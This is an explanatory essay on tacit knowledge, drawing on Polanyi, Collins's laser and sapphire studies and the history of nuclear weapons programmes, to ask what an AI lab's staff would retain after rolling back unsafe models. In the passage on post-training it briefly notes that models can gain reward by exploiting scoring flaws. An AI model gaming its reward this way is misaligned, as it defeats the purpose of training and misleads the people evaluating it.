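# Tacit knowledge in AI research teams and whether it can be lost or unlearned

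## What tacit knowledge is and why it matters when an AI project is rolled back

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. It passes between people mainly through practice and personal contact. Explicit knowledge is recorded in words, equations, diagrams or code, and anyone can copy it without the author's help. Difficult technical work needs both, and the term "know-how" includes both. Since the 1970s, sociologists and historians have looked for tacit knowledge in fields including laser physics, nuclear weapons design and veterinary surgery. Companies that train frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, are an obvious next place to look.

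Suppose a laboratory has gone through an accelerated run, a period in which AI systems do most of its research faster than its staff could, and then decides that its current models are unsafe. In a rollback, it withdraws them and returns to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). This restores a model from some months before, but the staff have since read the results, seen which ideas worked and perhaps changed their minds about what to try next. The practical question is what they still know, and whether they could repeat the project with only the older model to help them.

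A rollback in this sense affects only the models. Code, logs and written results remain unless someone deletes them too, but anything the newer models could do that nobody recorded is lost with their weights. The staff's knowledge is harder to assess. It includes facts, such as that a certain method worked, which are easy to write down, and skills and half-formed judgements, which an engineer might struggle to describe.

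### Knowing more than one can say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of how it works. To stay balanced, a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v has to steer toward the lean, along a curve whose radius r follows r ∝ v²/α. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gave this rule to point out that nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

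Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. People performing a skill rely on many small clues and movements while attending to the result. A pianist who starts to concentrate on their fingers can become unable to continue playing. Even an accurate description of these clues and movements therefore leaves the learner to put them together. Polanyi argued that teachers can point to examples, but pupils have to make their own effort to understand them. Medical students can recite the symptoms in a textbook and still spend weeks learning to see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

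People can also acquire such knowledge without noticing. Polanyi cited an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify them when asked. Another psychologist disputed the result for some years and then confirmed it. Learning syllables is very different from doing AI research, but the experiment suggests that staff debriefed after a rollback could not be relied on to list everything they had picked up.

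Explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. Someone who has learned a driving manual by heart still has to match its words to pedals and traffic, and thinks about the words less as the skill grows. Polanyi concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", since a reader must use tacit knowledge to understand and apply any text. Even a perfect archive of an AI project would therefore be useful only to readers with some of the right background, and its value would drop as such readers became scarce.

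The extent of tacit knowledge is disputed. Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, saw nothing in cycling that could not in principle be described, and recalled learning to ride by falling off, with no master to imitate. A sailor who can tie a knot but not describe it may only lack the words. Nyíri also noted that computer programs already handled parts of medical diagnosis, using rules of thumb that engineers had laboriously extracted from experts. Even so, he held that some knowledge exists only in the tradition through which people pass it on, and is lost when that tradition dissolves. Patient questioning might turn much of an AI laboratory's know-how into documents, but the rest would depend on a working community continuing to exist.

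Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, sorted tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of writing it down. In Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, he set out three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what another person needs to hear. A default setting that a machine-learning team never mentions, because everyone in the room uses it, belongs here.
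- Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with the body, as in riding a bicycle. The nearest thing in machine learning is reading a loss curve, the running plot of a model's error, and sensing trouble before the numbers show it. The fit is loose, since the work falls to a trained eye and hardly at all to the muscles.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins's example is a master baker, much of whose work a machine can take over, though not the judgement of how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable. Researchers' shared sense of what counts as a fair comparison between two methods is of this kind.

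Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can foresee how to spell out collective knowledge. The three kinds feel alike to a learner and usually occur together. So if people needed a visit to learn a technique, some of the knowledge was tacit at the time, but a better manual might have been enough.

### The TEA laser

To detect knowledge that its owners cannot state, Collins chose a task with an unmistakable result and asked who managed it, and with whose help. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and announced in early 1970. TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", and the difficulty lay in getting an even electrical discharge through gas at that pressure without an arc forming. The physics was cheap and small-scale, and anyone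 who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and at five in North America that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories he studied, apart from the inventors', learned through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff from a place that already had a laser running. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a long period. The source always had to be someone who had built a working laser. Two respondents each described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never made the laser work.

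One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One British group found the machining impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not knowing a rough shape was good enough wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. In another case, a member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that the success of somebody else's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered insignificant. He noticed this only because of his earlier experience, so what people learn from a demonstration evidently depends on what they can already do.

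The study has limits, several of which Collins named himself. He chose a new, experimental field because tacit skill would be easy to see there. The British universities also saw one another as rivals, and scientists admitted to answering questions without volunteering anything further. One claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Ordinary secrecy therefore explains part of the effect, and Collins later judged that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge, the shallowest of his three kinds. A lack of contact also did not make the task impossible, since a British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians. Missing tacit knowledge seems to have delayed capable groups and raised their expenses, sometimes so much that they gave up.

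### The quality factor of sapphire

Rivalry explains less in Collins's second case, where the people who had the skill worked hard to pass it on. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of material with a very high quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a material's vibrations die away. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had come close. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) described how the Glasgow group succeeded.

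To measure the Q, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to record how fast the ringing fades. Energy can leak away through friction between the thread and the crystal, through the thread itself or its clamp, or into leftover air. Each leak makes the Q look lower than it is, so the skill lies in removing the leaks.

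Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with a crystal Checkhov had left behind, and failed again. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week, including about ninety hours in the laboratory, they got a high reading. The Glasgow team had by then acquired the skill, and one of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

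Checkhov used fine Chinese silk thread where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he hung the crystal on a much shorter loop. He pumped the chamber for about half as long, which allowed more attempts in a day. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days before accepting a low reading as the true one. The Glasgow group called the main thing they learned "patience".

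Two of these points were already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and had even suggested pork fat. The book also included a drawing of a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take for a schematic. The words and the picture were explicit, but they did not convey how much grease to use or that the length in the drawing was meant literally.

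The case also shows why it helps to know that a result is real. A physicist told Collins that nobody would believe a helium–neon laser could work unless they already knew it could, because lining one up takes so much patience. Western groups persisted with sapphire for years because they had some trust in Moscow, and Glasgow's trust grew through contact even while its measurements kept failing. After a rollback, staff who had lived through an accelerated run would know from the first day that the work can be done. They might not know, as Glasgow came to, how long a human team has to keep trying before failure counts as evidence. Collins proposed that scientists routinely publish such information, for instance how many months and how many attempts a first success took, but figures for an AI system's attempts would be a poor guide to a human team's.

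A high reading was also possible without personal contact. An Australian group briefly reported independently repeating the Moscow result in July 1999, using tungsten wire. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that retold the episode, called the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot".

### Why knowledge fails to travel

Collins used the sapphire work to list five kinds of knowledge that experimenters can pass on during a visit but do not convey in a paper. In the table, A is the experimenter who has the skill and B is the one who wants to learn it.

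| Kind of knowledge | Why it does not reach B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | A keeps tricks of the trade back, or the journal has no room for them | Laser groups that showed visitors only part of their apparatus |
| Mismatched salience | A and B pay attention to different variables, so A does not mention the one that counts and B does not ask | The length of the loop holding the crystal |
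| Ostensive | Words and pictures fall short, and B has to see or feel the thing | The right amount of grease on a thread |
| Unrecognised | A does something that matters without realising it, and B copies the habit on a visit | Features of the thread and clamp whose importance emerged only as the two groups worked together |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, and perhaps no one can find out | Forming acceptable sentences in a native language |

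Collins found no clear instance of the last kind in the sapphire case, since both groups shared a broad scientific language. Unrecognised knowledge is a particular problem for anyone planning a rollback, because people cannot put it in a handover document if nobody knows it is there. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes Polanyi's earlier observation that an apprentice picks up rules that the master himself does not explicitly know.

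The amount of tacit knowledge in a field also changes over time. People spread it through contact, and better theory lets them write some of it down as instructions. Engineers can also build it into equipment, which is called black-boxing. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article mainly about nuclear weapons. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it.

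Black-boxing a skill is usually a gain as long as the tool that replaces it remains available. In an accelerated run, the newer models would be that tool, and a rollback would remove them along with whatever skill they had replaced. Mathematics offers an early sign of how this could look. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rootless" for AI-produced results that no human holds tacitly, which people can check but find hard to teach or extend. It draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions now often come from people who cannot answer questions about them. Two of the paper's four authors work for a company that sells the memory technology it recommends as a remedy, but Tao's observation does not depend on that remedy. His observation also closely describes the position of staff who have a correct result but have not worked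 through how it was reached.

### Where judgement enters the training of a model

Training a large model gives fewer clear pass-or-fail results than building a laser, and staff have to make many decisions before they get any.

The work begins with data. Staff gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much of each source to include. They cannot test every mixture at full size, so they rely on small experiments and on memory of what helped last time. They design the model in the same way, training a series of small models, plotting how the error falls as models and datasets grow, and extending the line to the size they intend to build. Drawing the line is arithmetic, but guessing which of a dozen improvements in the small models will still help in the large one is closer to what Collins's physicists called black art.

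Next comes the main training run, the computation that sets the weights. The model predicts the next fragment of text, over and over, and the computation nudges the weights so as to reduce the error. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips fail along the way, and now and then the error jumps. Staff can wait for it to settle, make the nudges smaller, or reload a checkpoint from shortly before the jump and skip the data that came with it. Waiting too long wastes expensive computing time, and so does interfering with a harmless wobble. (Reloading a checkpoint in the middle of a run is routine repair. It has little in common with the rollback of a whole project beyond the saved file.)

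Staff then post-train the raw model, using example answers, ratings and rewards for completed tasks to make it useful. Models can gain reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so somebody has to notice when the transcripts look wrong even though the scores are excellent. Finally, staff evaluate the result. A new method may seem to beat an old one only because its inventors tuned it more carefully, or because test questions leaked into the training data. People who have been misled this way before are quicker to suspect it.

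Much of this is recorded. Training code is written down, and software can log every setting and step of a run, which gives an AI laboratory a far fuller record than a laser group had in 1970. The logs show what somebody did, but often not which alternatives they rejected or why a particular fluctuation seemed harmless. In an accelerated run, AI systems would make most of these choices, and staff would mainly see the outcomes.

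### What the later cases have to settle

The laser and sapphire studies show that the tacit share of know-how can be large enough to stop competent people for years, but both concern young techniques and hand-built apparatus. Collins's later view that much of the laser knowledge was relational suggests that good records could reduce that share considerably. The most direct test is whether outsiders can rebuild something from its documents, and how much longer they take than the original builders.

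The two studies don't show how fast tacit knowledge fades, because everyone in them was still practising. Knowledge depreciation is the rate at which the benefit of past experience declines when work slows or stops, so estimating it requires cases where that happened.

The two studies suggest that watching may not be enough to acquire tacit knowledge, which is fairly discouraging for anyone hoping to repeat an accelerated run from memory. Laser builders who had visited a successful laboratory often failed at their first attempt and had to telephone or go back, and the Glasgow group needed a second summer with Checkhov. In both cases the learners watched, tried it themselves, failed and asked again. After a rollback, staff could not ask again because the newer model would be gone. But staff at an AI laboratory are already practised in much of the work, which ought to help them as it helped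 the Canadian who spotted the transformer. They would also keep any reports the models had produced.

Know-how can be lost in different ways, which call for different remedies. It can fade in people who stay in their jobs but no longer do the work, even if nothing is deleted. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists, who found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after a few months of routine AI assistance. An organisation can also lose know-how overnight when people leave. That know-how may survive in people who now work for a competitor, so one laboratory's loss doesn't necessarily mean the know-how is gone everywhere. If enough practitioners everywhere retire or move on, the technology could be uninvented, meaning that people would have to reinvent it even though documents about it survive.

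Unlearning here means deliberately removing know-how from people or organisations, although in machine learning the word usually means deleting the influence of particular data from a model. Engineers cannot forget on command that a method worked. A laboratory can disband the team, destroy its records and forbid the practice that maintains the skill, but after that it has to wait for skills to fade and people to leave, neither of which it fully controls.

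## The spread of the atomic bomb and the argument that it could be uninvented

Nuclear weapons programmes are closer in size and cost to a frontier AI laboratory than Collins's laser builders were, who worked in small groups with cheap equipment. The programmes employed hundreds or thousands of people and cost enormous sums, and several of them began with another country's plans. The idea of uninvention also comes from work on nuclear weapons. The conventional view is that nobody can undo the discovery of the bomb, which one group of American defence scholars likened to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this view overlooks half of what a bomb-maker has to know.

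The argument rests on a difference in how explicit and tacit knowledge survive. Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies will outlast anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit skills decay when people stop practising them, and disappear when the people who have them die if nobody else has learned them. Because no complete instructions exist, anyone who wants a lost skill back has to develop it again, which may be as hard as it was the first time. They may also be unable to tell whether they have recovered the old skill or made a new one, as with archaeologists who have taught themselves to chip flint tools. If building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, a pause of perhaps two generations could therefore leave people unable to build them even if they still had the diagrams.

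The whole argument depends on that "if". MacKenzie and Spinardi supported it with the wartime history of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first bombs; interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories; and the record of how other countries later acquired the bomb.

### A laboratory planned for forty-three people

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would become the director of Los Alamos, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plans for the laboratory, with six theoretical physicists and six assistants, twelve experimentalists and fourteen assistants, and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because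 he thought the rest would be easy once the nuclear material arrived. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

The physicists had reason to be confident. When the laboratory opened in April 1943, Robert Serber's five lectures to the recruits already contained the basic idea of the bomb, and nuclear physics was mature enough to predict its power fairly well. Most of the trouble came from other parts of the work. They had expected to buy one major component from the armed forces but ended up designing most of it themselves. In 1944 they found that plutonium from large reactors differed in a crucial respect from the tiny samples they had studied, which forced them to abandon one of their designs. The alternative required a branch of physics that few of them knew. Their first attempts were too formal and mathematical, and most of the intuitive understanding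 reportedly came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British expert on the motion of fluids. By the end, the laboratory had changed from something like a university physics department into a large organisation of people with specialised jobs.

Not all of this growth is evidence of tacit knowledge. Some of it followed from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. The surprise about plutonium could have been explained on a single page to anyone who came later. MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that the physicists may only have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They doubted this, but admitted that historians of the project had not been looking for the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Los Alamos is better evidence that experts can badly underestimate the total know-how a task needs, especially outside their own discipline, than of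 how much of that know-how was tacit. Experts might similarly underestimate how many people it would take to rebuild an AI system from its papers.

### What the weapons designers said

By the 1980s the laboratories had spent four decades making their knowledge explicit. Designers relied on programs of 100,000 to a million lines and had access to the world's fastest computers. Yet the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs were approximations. One said that they explained at best 95 percent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half. A prediction of a test's explosive power counted as "pretty good" if it was within 25 percent of the measured result, and sometimes a program gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

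The designers also relied on what they called "judgment", a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes would matter. One had tried to put it all into a classified textbook and failed because "it's too dynamic". A recruit with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy across the country's two design laboratories.

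Judgement was also shared among the designers. Younger designers learned it by working beside senior ones, who reviewed their simulations and rejected most of their proposals. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one idea in twenty reached a full test. The factories also depended on the designers' judgement. When a part was scratched, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer had to decide whether the scratch mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and production workers learned to fill the gaps themselves.

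The people giving this testimony had an interest in being believed. Governments were discussing a permanent ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing could maintain judgement was an argument against the ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

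That answer about motives is fair, but there is another problem. All but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. One source said that much of the physics of larger, simpler designs was "quite forgiving". The figures of five and ten years therefore apply to work at the limit of the technology, and a first, crude weapon might need much less. Machine learning probably has a similar gap between matching the best model of the day and training a competent one.

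### Britain's manual from memory

If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with nuclear material and good plans should have found it straightforward to build a bomb. If tacit knowledge mattered, even a team with plans would have had to repeat much of the original work, and might have ended up with a different bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi assembled the dates below, which cover the five countries with the best-documented programmes.

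| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Close contact with an earlier design team | Set out to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | No | No |

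Britain had the best chance of copying the American bomb directly. MacKenzie and Spinardi say it had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, while Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, counted nineteen. They took an active part in the work. Otto Frisch and Egon Bretscher each led a research group, Rudolf Peierls worked on the mathematics of blast waves, and William Penney calculated the effects of the explosions. Penney later ran the British weapons programme.

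In 1946 an American law ended the collaboration. The British scientists had to leave their written records at Los Alamos and, as Piccolo notes, lost access even to their own reports. The last of them left in April 1947, and the two countries did not resume sharing until 1958. Back in Britain, the veterans compiled what they called "a working manual" from memory, hoping to reproduce the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". The most helpful contributor was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been spying for the Soviet Union. Passing on the laboratory's work had given him an outstanding memory of it, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers with him.

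The manual was good but incomplete. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain clearly how it was supposed to work. But these twenty or so people, though well placed, had not done every job in a laboratory of thousands. They knew what certain finished parts should be like but had never made them. Their knowledge of how to work plutonium was "sketchy", and none of them had learned to make some of the basic equipment for it. They had to repeat experiments because the detailed numbers were still in New Mexico. Engineers often had to invent production techniques, which the women on the production line then had to practise until they could use them reliably.

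The staffing plans, like Manley's, proved far too small. In November 1944 officials imagined a post-war research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone.

The British bomb ended up differing from the American one. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board. They planned to finish the assembly in flight, then worried that this could cause an accident, and in September 1950 Penney reluctantly changed the central part of the design. The team changed it again in mid-1951. Each change gave up some of what one participant had called "the safe feeling" of making something known to work. The team rushed through the final year, solving serious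 problems at the last moment, and tested the bomb successfully in October 1952.

The British programme took five years, compared with about three for the original, but missing skills explain only part of the difference. Other government departments were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money. Its first plutonium-producing reactor did not start until October 1950, so it could not have built a plutonium bomb in 1949 however skilled its designers were. But the designers were still solving problems of design and manufacture in 1952, so the supply of plutonium was not the only cause of delay. Because of the veterans, Britain evidently did not have to discover the principle or the main components, but it still had to do most of the practical work.

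After a rollback, an AI laboratory's staff would still have their records, which the British lacked, but the British veterans had at least done their share of the original work by hand.

### Plans without veterans

By contrast, nobody on the Soviet bomb project had worked at Los Alamos, but Fuchs had supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the documents in 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided to copy the American one first because that was safer.

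The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years. Khariton asked for seventy people for his new laboratory and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists had little experience of mass production, and in 1948 the project had to bring in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. The finished bomb differed only slightly from the American one.

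Khariton gave two accounts of how much the plans had helped. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov wrote that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". He had a reason to stress this, since they were answering claims that spies rather than physicists had made the Soviet bomb. But he told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that the stolen plans had brought the test forward by "two or three years". The statements are compatible if the team mainly used the plans to decide where to direct its work. By Khariton's own estimate, then, a detailed description cut the work from six or seven years to four, a large saving, but building the bomb was still far harder than copying a document.

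He also told Higgins that his team repeated all the American calculations to check that the material was not disinformation. Some of the repeated work therefore came from distrust, and the staff of a single AI laboratory would have less reason to distrust their own records. Another physicist, Peter Kapitsa, had objected to copying from the start, and wrote to Stalin that "the American way is very long and expensive". Reinventing something does not necessarily produce a worse version, since two years after the copy, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that Khariton described as much smaller and twice as powerful.

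Pakistan's programme is more relevant to the question of material, though the evidence is much thinner. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Dennis, relying on news reports, adds that China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If both reports are right, Pakistan had a tested design and some of the material, but by one account it still needed several years to master the design. An American official reportedly said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

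Livermore's early failures are better documented, and a shortage of material played no part in them. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data and to the American stock of nuclear material, but only a few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Both its tests in the spring of 1953 failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and it had no success until March 1955. Tense relations between the laboratories limited the face-to-face help that might have made up for its staff's inexperience. But Livermore had also chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures partly reflect ambition. A team that had followed the older laboratory's designs might have succeeded much sooner.

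### Successes that need explaining

All the first atomic tests outside the United States that were known in 1995, when the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, seem to have worked. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams managed this without extensive contact with anyone who had designed a bomb, so the skill cannot pass only from person to person. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted this, and argued that these programmes recreated the skill with great effort. The French project had more than 750 people in 1957, excluding plutonium producers, and three times as many two years later. China's took about nine years and several hundred thousand people, including peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. Soviet advisers, whom their Chinese colleagues remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak", had been little help with weapons design.

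The success of these first tests is also less surprising given how expensive nuclear material was. Nobody had any reason to save money on preparation, and teams rehearsed whatever they could without using the material. AI laboratories do something similar when they train many small models before committing to a large training run.

Hydrogen bombs fit the argument less well. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge may matter less at this stage than in building a first atomic bomb, and their interviewees were more confident of the theory here. But each country also began this stage with an experienced team and working factories, so the dates could equally show how useful tacit knowledge is once people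 have it.

The dates are a poor measure of how hard it is to design a nuclear weapon, because every country in the table also had to produce its nuclear material. Nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The countries also differed in urgency, money and existing industry. For these reasons MacKenzie and Spinardi declined to give any figure for how long the design takes. The histories support the weaker claim that plans did not remove the need for a large organisation to work through many practical problems.

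### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tried to find out whether a state could design an atomic bomb using only explicit knowledge from public sources. American analysts had been worrying about the "Nth country", whichever state would be the next to acquire the bomb. The fullest account of the study comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that obtained the heavily censored reports.

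The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing of classified weapons work. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the oversight committee only in writing, so that no "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would tell them whether they were on the right track. The managers evidently recognized that experts can convey much without meaning to.

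After three person-years of work, the team had a complete design, which underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. A weapons designer told them only after their last briefing that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. They had chosen a more demanding design than they needed, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and believed they could have finished a simpler one much sooner.

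Three novices who had no contact with experienced designers except on paper produced a design that those designers thought would work, which casts doubt on the claim that designers need five to ten years of apprenticeship. The result suggests that the tacit part of designing a basic weapon, rather than a refined one, is fairly small, or at least that able physicists bring enough of it from their general training. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes further and concludes that the limiting factor was access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how.

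That conclusion is too strong, because nobody built the device. The experimenters assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a test site. The report estimated that producing the plutonium would require facilities costing about $60 million, with running costs of some $10 million a year and several hundred employees. The experimenters also assumed that the parts could be made to the required standard, which had taken the British and Soviet teams much of their effort. Drawings detailed enough for a machine shop don't show that the parts could be made, since the British had lacked the skill to make parts they could fully describe.

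The experimenters also had more expert help than "public sources" implies. According to Nautilus, when they wanted to run a test they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real programme would have had to build the apparatus, get the experiment to work and decide whether to trust the result. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, placed the three experimenters in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. He also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult".

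The comparable achievement in machine learning would be for capable newcomers to write a sound plan for a training run when they could ask experienced staff how each small trial would have turned out. That would be impressive, but it would not show whether they could keep the actual run going.

### Buying the skill in a box

At Los Alamos in the 1940s, teams of women spent weeks on arithmetic that any computer now does at once. Software descended from the weapons laboratories' own code is now on sale, as is much of the specialised equipment that early bomb programmes had to invent. Black-boxing of this kind makes building a bomb easier, and if it continued far enough, the old tacit knowledge would no longer matter.

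MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq to test whether published information and purchased equipment were enough to build an atomic bomb. The Iraqi programme, which inspectors dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War, had begun in the mid-1970s with generous funding, plenty of computing power and a large trained workforce. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly and bought advanced equipment from companies in at least seven countries, but they still had to learn how to get good results from it. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs. An American weapons designer judged each better than the last, but none was a final, practical design. One assessment called the lack of skilled people the programme's "Achilles heel".

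Iraq's programme was hardly a clean test, because in 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium. That left the programme with a harder way of obtaining material, and inspectors disagreed about how close it had come to success. Libya relied even more heavily on buying what it needed. According to Dennis, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised it a complete production system, though it is unclear who in Libya could have operated one. The country would have depended on its supplier for every skill that was not built into the equipment.

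### Why reinvention would be easier the second time

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate how thoroughly the bomb could be uninvented. One is that everyone now knows a bomb is possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, telling a 1945 inquiry that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off". Before Hiroshima, the Soviet government had not been convinced that a bomb justified the expense, and its research effort was modest. Within weeks of Hiroshima, it had an all-out programme. Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that a country did not need to be a superpower to build a bomb. Dobson, looking back on the Nth Country Experiment, thought the team's big advantage over the wartime scientists had been knowing that a bomb could work.

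A success reveals that a goal is feasible and also which approaches work. Los Alamos had pursued two materials and two types of design at once because nobody knew which would work. The Soviet team knew that both materials had worked, so it could safely concentrate on one at first. Staff who had watched an accelerated run would have the same kind of advantage. Even if they couldn't reproduce a method, they would know which of many plausible directions had worked and could skip the rest. That knowledge is hard to lose and can easily leak because it can be stated in a sentence.

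Another reason is that much of the relevant skill exists outside weapons laboratories, in nuclear power stations and in ordinary military engineering. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, looked at where countries found their experts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their services abroad, but they did not move to hostile states in large numbers. Countries that made progress had nearly always used their own people, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories, often on civilian projects.

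Even so, they had to learn some things from their own mistakes. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost a significant number of the machines they were building before they traced the fault to a small habit of the assembly workers. Although they had all the materials and plenty of written information, the mistake probably delayed them by weeks, but it did not stop them. Capable teams with experience in a neighbouring field typically make up for missing tacit knowledge in this way. Frontier AI has far more neighbouring fields than the bomb did, since ordinary software and machine-learning work exercises many of the same skills.

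Finally, the known programmes may all have been more elaborate than necessary. Most aimed at an arsenal rather than a single crude weapon, and a group with stolen material and modest aims might need much less skill. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, written for a general audience, Mackenzie and Spinardi said that nothing in their research ruled this out. This is a serious concession, because the case for uninvention then depends on controlling the material as well as on letting skills lapse.

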